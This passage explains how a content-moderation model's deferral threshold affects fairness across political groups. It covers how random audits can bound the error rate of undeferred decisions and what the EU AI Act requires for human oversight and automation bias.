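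A single threshold can also send one group's posts to reviewers more often. If the model has learned less about a small party's slang, its scores for that party's posts may stay closer to the middle. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal deferral rates at every threshold only if their scores have the same distribution. Groups with different distributions may still have equal rates at one threshold, so a platform that finds equal rates at 0.8 can't assume them at 0.85. Equal rates also don't guarantee that the model is equally accurate for each group.

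People who favour equal deferral rates point out that deferral itself affects users. If the platform hides a post until someone has reviewed it, the group with more deferrals is slower to join the debate. If the post stays up, the same group gets extra time before a removal. The higher uncertainty may also be the developer's fault, for using too little training data from that group. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a neutral threshold could then amount to indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, unless whoever uses it can show that it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. The Act's protected characteristics include race and religion or belief, but it does not list party membership. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) provides a method for platforms that want to fix a deferral rate for each group.

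The argument against equal rates is that harder cases need more review. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, found deferral rates of 15% to 18% for younger year groups and 22% to 29% for older ones. By the study's standard, this wasn't unfair, because no group's rate was too high for the difficulty of its cases. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 posts about Party A are contested, but only 100 of 1,000 about Party B, and reviewers have time for 400 posts. They can review every contested post. If they have to take 200 from each party instead, the system decides 100 contested posts about Party A without review, while reviewers read 100 clear posts about Party B.

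A platform should decide whether to equalise deferral rates based on why they differ. It can find out by using swap pairs and by comparing political posts on which human moderators split equally. If posts that moderators find equally hard have different deferral rates, the scores are at fault, and the platform should correct them or set separate thresholds. If the difference disappears after matching, equalising the overall rates would only take reviewers away from the posts that need them. Either way, a platform should not count on deferral to make an unfair model fair. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, found that abstaining reduced errors but had no reliable effect on two common measures of group fairness.

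### Auditing what nobody deferred

Reviewers can't correct errors they never see, and a model that repeats an error with high confidence on every run never sends it to them. Errors that reviewers never see can even be the majority. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the published accuracies imply that the model made about 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people, and the other 125 or so were among sentences on which the model's confidence was above the threshold.

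Only random checks of the automatic decisions can find such errors. Suppose people check 300 and find none. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If auditors check 300 cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If they find one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

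With 10,000 automatic decisions a day, an error rate just under 1% still allows almost 100 daily errors. The limit also applies only to the average across all posts. If 30 of the 300 posts are political and all 30 decisions are correct, the error rate on political posts could still be as high as 9.5%. To show that the error rate is below 1% for posts about each party, the platform needs about 300 error-free checks per party.

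Auditors should work without seeing the model's answer, for the same reasons as reviewers. If they notice only 80% of errors, an audit of 300 posts that finds no errors puts the true error rate below 1.2% instead of 1%, and seeing a confident answer could make them notice even fewer. Auditors can't count errors on contested posts, but they can count how often the system acted alone on a post that splits a panel.

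Audits also provide training data from outside the review queue. Lykouris and Weng point out that a system trained only on reviewed posts learns from a selective sample, because its deferrals determine which posts get labels. They add a separate queue, limited to one post at a time, for posts whose labels would most improve later decisions. This queue can't replace an audit because its posts aren't chosen at random.

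### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026).

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Handling political posts doesn't by itself make a moderation model high-risk, so a platform has to check whether its system falls under either annex.

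The Act also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences. Making reviewers aware of the problem is unlikely to be enough. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the model's output could be misleading, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still made mistakes by following it.
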